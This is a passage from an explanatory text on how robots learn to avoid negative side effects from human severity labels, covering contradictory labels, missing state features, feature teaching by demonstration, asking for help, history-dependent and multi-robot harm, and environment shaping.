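The formats produce different penalties, but each gives the same penalty to every push. If the penalty is p and every step is a push, the three routes from the earlier examples total 10(1 + p), 12(1 + p) and 18(1 + p). The planner takes the ten-step route with two severe marks, whatever p is. The penalty discourages pushing but does not steer the planner toward the clean floor. Slack does not help either, because the shortest route also has the lowest predicted penalty.

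The slack calculation fails too. If the program disables every action with a predicted penalty above 2.5, it disables all pushing under strict approval and reports that harm is unavoidable. With exact penalties, it disables nothing and reports that no slack is needed. Both answers are wrong, because a clean 18-step route exists.

The car can avoid splashing people by slowing down, but it cannot tell where it needs to. If one cell in ten has a puddle and driving fast through a puddle has an average penalty of 7, the forest predicts 0.7 for every fast move. A slow move is one unit worse for the car's own objective than a fast one, so a weighted planner drives fast everywhere and splashes people. If one cell in five has a puddle, the prediction rises to 1.4, and the car drives slowly the whole way. A lexicographic planner with a slack of 4 would slow down in four arbitrary cells. On a 20-cell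 trip with two puddles, four randomly chosen cells include both puddles only about 3% of the time.

### Contradictory labels and an error that stays level

The clearest symptom is that cases with identical features have different labels. A team can measure this before training anything:

c = Σ (n_x − m_x) / N

Here n_x is the number of labels on cases with feature values x, m_x is the count of the most common label among them, and N is the total number of labels. No classifier that uses only these features can have an error rate below c on this data. In the example, c is 0.3.

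Another symptom is that more labels barely reduce the error. The penalties in the example have a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 64 = 11. If the program averages n labels, its expected squared error on a new push is 11(1 + 1/n), which is 11.11 after 100 labels and 11.01 after 1,000. With the surface type included, one correct label for each surface would bring the error to 0. Plotting the error on held-back labels against the number of training labels can therefore show whether to collect more. If the curve is still falling, more labels will help. If it has levelled off well above 0, the problem is in the features or the answers.

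Both checks should use only labels that a person gave. Plain corrections mark untried actions as severe, which creates contradictions even when the features are complete. The count c can also be too low if most feature combinations have only one label, because a contradiction needs at least two.

Rare harm may produce no contradictions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the term "state representation noise" for labels from many real situations that look the same to the agent. They treat a single "unacceptable" label as proof that the agent's action is wrong in at least one of those situations, but no number of "acceptable" labels as proof that it is right in all of them. If an action does harm in 5% of the situations, there is a 36% chance that 20 randomly chosen ones will all be harmless.

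### Asking again about the same situation

Careless labelling also produces contradictions, so the team has to find out whether the cause is carelessness or missing state features. It can show the same person the same situations again later, in a different order. The person must see the actual situation, for example in a short video clip, because a description such as "pushing = yes" would be just as ambiguous the second time. The program should therefore store a clip or photograph with each label.

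Suppose a person labels 20 clips of pushes, 14 as harmless and six as severe, and then labels them all again. If each answer is independently wrong with probability e, and there are only two possible answers, the two answers about a clip differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If all the pushes were really harmless and the six severe labels were mistakes, e would be about 0.3, and the person should change about eight of the 20 answers. If only one answer changes, e is nearer 0.03. Random mistakes would then account for about one wrong label among the 20, so the clips probably differ in something that the features leave out.

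The person may remember the first answers, and may also make the same mistake twice. A second labeller helps with consistent mistakes. The team can also vary how much of the scene the clip shows, which separates several causes:

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about the same clip change | Careless answers or a vague rule | Clarify the rule and combine repeated answers |
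| Each clip keeps its answer, but clips with identical features differ | A missing feature | Add or teach the feature, ask for help, or change the room |
| The answer changes when the clip includes the earlier part of the trip | Harm that depends on history | Label whole trips |
| The answer changes when the clip includes the other robots | Harm that several robots cause together | Label their joint actions |

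### Adding a feature

Sometimes the robot already has the information, but the learning program does not use it. The team can compare the clips in a contradictory group, list the differences, and look for a sensor reading or map entry that records each one. Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their survey that when a person gives the feedback, it may be enough for the robot to observe the conditions that trigger the side effect.

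Surface type is easy to add because it stays the same from trip to trip. A map can supply it for each location without changing the planner's states. Pedestrians move, so the car needs a sensor and the planner needs a state variable for them.

If nobody can name the difference, the team can add the robot's coordinates as a stand-in. The forest can then learn where the rug is, but it needs labels from all parts of the room, and its predictions become wrong when someone moves the rug.

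The team should judge any new feature on held-back labels, because splitting the data into smaller groups can never raise c. Even a useless feature, such as whether the clip number is odd, may therefore seem to remove contradictions.

### Teaching a feature by demonstration

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) let a person teach a robot arm a feature that its designers left out. In their example, the arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and the person pushes it aside. To test whether its existing features can explain the push, the program assumes that a person chooses a corrected path τ with probability proportional to e^(βR(τ)), where R is the reward under those features, and estimates β. A high β means that the features explain the correction well. If the only features are the arm's height above the table and the tilt of the cup, a sideways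 push improves neither, so the estimate of β is low. When it falls below a threshold, the program asks the person to teach it a new feature.

The person does this with feature traces. To teach "close to the laptop", they place the arm above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance. The program assumes that the feature's value φ falls along the way, and models the chance that state s has a higher value than state s′ as

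P(s > s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

The program then trains a small neural network to make the observed order of states likely. A trace of 39 states, the average in the study, gives 741 ordered pairs, so ten traces give more than 7,000. The program adds the new feature to the reward with a weight of 0, then uses the original push to adjust that weight.

Bobu and colleagues compared this with learning a whole reward function from demonstrations. In three tasks on a physical arm, each with one feature missing, their method came closer to the true reward at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more states. They also asked 12 people to teach three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. The learned features were much closer to those taught by experts than to untrained ones. The difference from the experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096),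 but a study of 12 people could easily miss a real difference. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach, which an owner would have to work out alone. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, an extended account from 2022, also covers offline reward learning.

A team using severity labels could borrow only the teaching step and give the new feature to the forest, which would leave the tested task reward unchanged. This seems best suited to features that change gradually, such as distance from a glass bowl. Bobu and colleagues expect people to find sharp boundaries cumbersome to teach, which would include the edge of a rug. The raw data must also contain the relevant information. Their program received the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects, so it could compute the distance to the laptop. More traces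 would not help a robot that cannot locate the laptop.

### Asking for help where the robot may be wrong

A robot without the right sensor can still learn where its plans tend to fail, provided that the missing feature correlates with something it does observe. A car that cannot recognise ambulances may notice that trouble often involves large vehicles of a certain colour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use such correlations to predict blind spots. Their program works as follows:

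1. Combine the labels for each state, using the rule that a safe state never receives an "unacceptable" label when people judge the agent's actions directly.
2. Train a random forest on the combined labels, repeating the rare blind-spot examples so that the forest does not ignore them.
3. Use 30% of the data, held back from training, to choose a threshold that flags about as many states as the training data suggests.
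4. When the agent reaches a flagged state, ask a person what to do.

In their Flappy Bird variant, the agent trained on a lenient overseer's corrections asked for help at 14% of its steps. This closed 58% of the gap in score between never asking and always asking, but the agent still made serious mistakes. The threshold for asking counts a needless question and a missed error as equally bad, so a team that worries more about damage should lower it.

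When the same state needs different actions on two occasions, no policy that depends only on the state can be right both times, so replanning cannot avoid the problem. Asking can, but somebody has to be available to answer.

### Harm that depends on history

A missing feature can also be something that happened earlier. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes a passenger who tolerates an occasional fast drive through a puddle but not frequent ones. Under one of the paper's rules, driving fast through puddles with nobody nearby becomes a mild side effect when it takes up more than 25% of the trip. On a 20-move trip, five such moves are harmless and six are a mild side effect. No fixed penalty per move can represent this, because five times the penalty would have to be 0 and six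 times it would have to be 5, the penalty for a mild side effect.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore ask people to label whole trips, usually by the worst side effect in each. A program then learns a finite-state controller, a small set of memory nodes with rules for moving between them. At each step, a labelling function turns the robot's situation into a few true-or-false facts, such as "high speed" and "puddle with pedestrians". These facts determine the probability of moving to each node, and the controller outputs a severity level at the end of the trip. The training data doesn't include the nodes each trip passed through, so the program alternates between estimating them and adjusting the rules to fit.

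The planner combines each state of the robot with each node of the controller. If the box problem has 450 states and the controller has six nodes, there are 2,700 combinations. The planner maximises the task reward within a slack, while keeping the expected frequency of each kind of side effect below a limit α. The published constraint discounts this frequency, so when the label arrives only at the end of a trip, a limit of 0.1 with γ = 0.95 lets about 20% of 14-step trips cause the side effect. An owner should therefore take the length of the trip into account when setting α.

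Srivastava and colleagues report that their method needed little data and outperformed the 2020 method in two test problems. That result partly reflects the design of the test problems, since the earlier method cannot represent history. The new method also relies on the designer to choose the true-or-false facts. If "pedestrian nearby" is not among them, the controller cannot learn it, so the missing-feature problem remains.

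Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) avoid that list in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* by training a recurrent neural network, which reads a trip one step at a time, to predict the trip's severity level. The owner sets the tolerable share of trips for each level, such as 5% mild and 0% severe, instead of choosing penalty numbers. During training, the program raises an internal weight on a level while its share is over the limit and lowers the weight while the share is under. This works with continuous states and actions, which the 2020 method could not handle. However, the network is harder to inspect than a six-node controller, and it still cannot detect what the state leaves out entirely.

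When the owner can state the rule, adding a counter to the state may be enough. If grass recovers from two crossings but not from a third, a count from 0 to 3 turns 450 states into 1,800. The state then shows which crossing is the third, so people can label one action at a time. Srivastava and colleagues warn that such additions can make the task too hard to plan. A team can also only count things that it already suspects.

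### Harm that several robots cause together

A robot's features may leave out another robot. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) describes warehouse robots in adjacent rooms, where certain floors make a loud noise if neighbours push boxes over them at the same time. One robot alone causes no side effect, so the same action by one robot would get contradictory labels depending on what its neighbour was doing.

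Averaging leads both robots to overreact. If the noise has a penalty of 5 and the neighbour is pushing half the time, each robot learns a penalty of 2.5 for its noisy floor, and a weighted planner takes a two-step detour around it. The two robots take four extra steps in total, when one of them could have waited for a single step.

Choudhury and colleagues attach the penalty to the joint action of each group that can cause harm together, and add up the groups:

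R_N(s, a) = Σ R_l(s_l, a_l)

Here s_l and a_l are the states and actions of the robots in group l. Each robot first learns its own task separately. The robots then choose actions together to reduce the joint penalty, while each stays within its own slack.

Grouping also limits the number of labels needed. One robot in the box problem has 1,800 state-action pairs, so two have 3.24 million joint pairs and four have about 10 trillion. With the features "pushing" and "surface type", each robot has only six combinations, and a pair of neighbours has 36. A person could label those directly. Choudhury and colleagues instead show a person either randomly drawn joint actions or trips by all the robots, and the person approves or disapproves.

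They report that coordinated robots caused less harm than uncoordinated ones in two test problems. The method assumes that feedback is error-free and that the designer already knows which robots can affect each other. The second assumption matters most when the cause of the harm is still unclear, because leaving a neighbour out of the group leaves out another feature.

### Changing the room

If the robot cannot learn to recognise a rug, the owner can cover it. The 2022 environment-shaping algorithm of Saisubramanian and colleagues needs no harm-related features in the robot's model, because a person judges the damage. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

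1. The robot plans for its task alone and shows the person some sample trips.
2. The person estimates the penalty on those trips and stops if it is tolerable.
3. Otherwise, the person picks the change with the highest utility, which is the expected reduction in penalty minus the cost of the change.
4. The robot plans again in the changed room. If it can no longer do its task within the slack, the person undoes the change.

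The algorithm keeps the layout with the lowest penalty. It also stops when no remaining change is worth its cost.

Suppose a rug covers 12 cells and the robot's route crosses three of them, with a penalty of 5 each. In the published box problem, removing a rug subtracts 0.4 per cell from the utility, and covering it with a protective sheet subtracts 0.2. Removal therefore has a utility of 15 − 4.8 = 10.2 and the sheet has 15 − 2.4 = 12.6, so the person chooses the sheet, and the robot's route does not change.

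The driving version tests the missing-feature problem directly, because the car's state contains only its location, not potholes. The available changes included filling potholes and lowering speed limits, and the car had a slack of 25%. Ten sample trips were enough to find a change that prevented all side effects when the person could try every change, but some harm remained when the person could try only four. Learning from feedback did not solve the problem, and Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute this failure to the car's limited state.

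These simulations assume that the person can predict the robot's route from a few trips and knows what each change costs. The robot also does the same task every time. In a home where it does several tasks, a barrier that protects the rug during one task may block its path during another, and a second robot may have to go around it.
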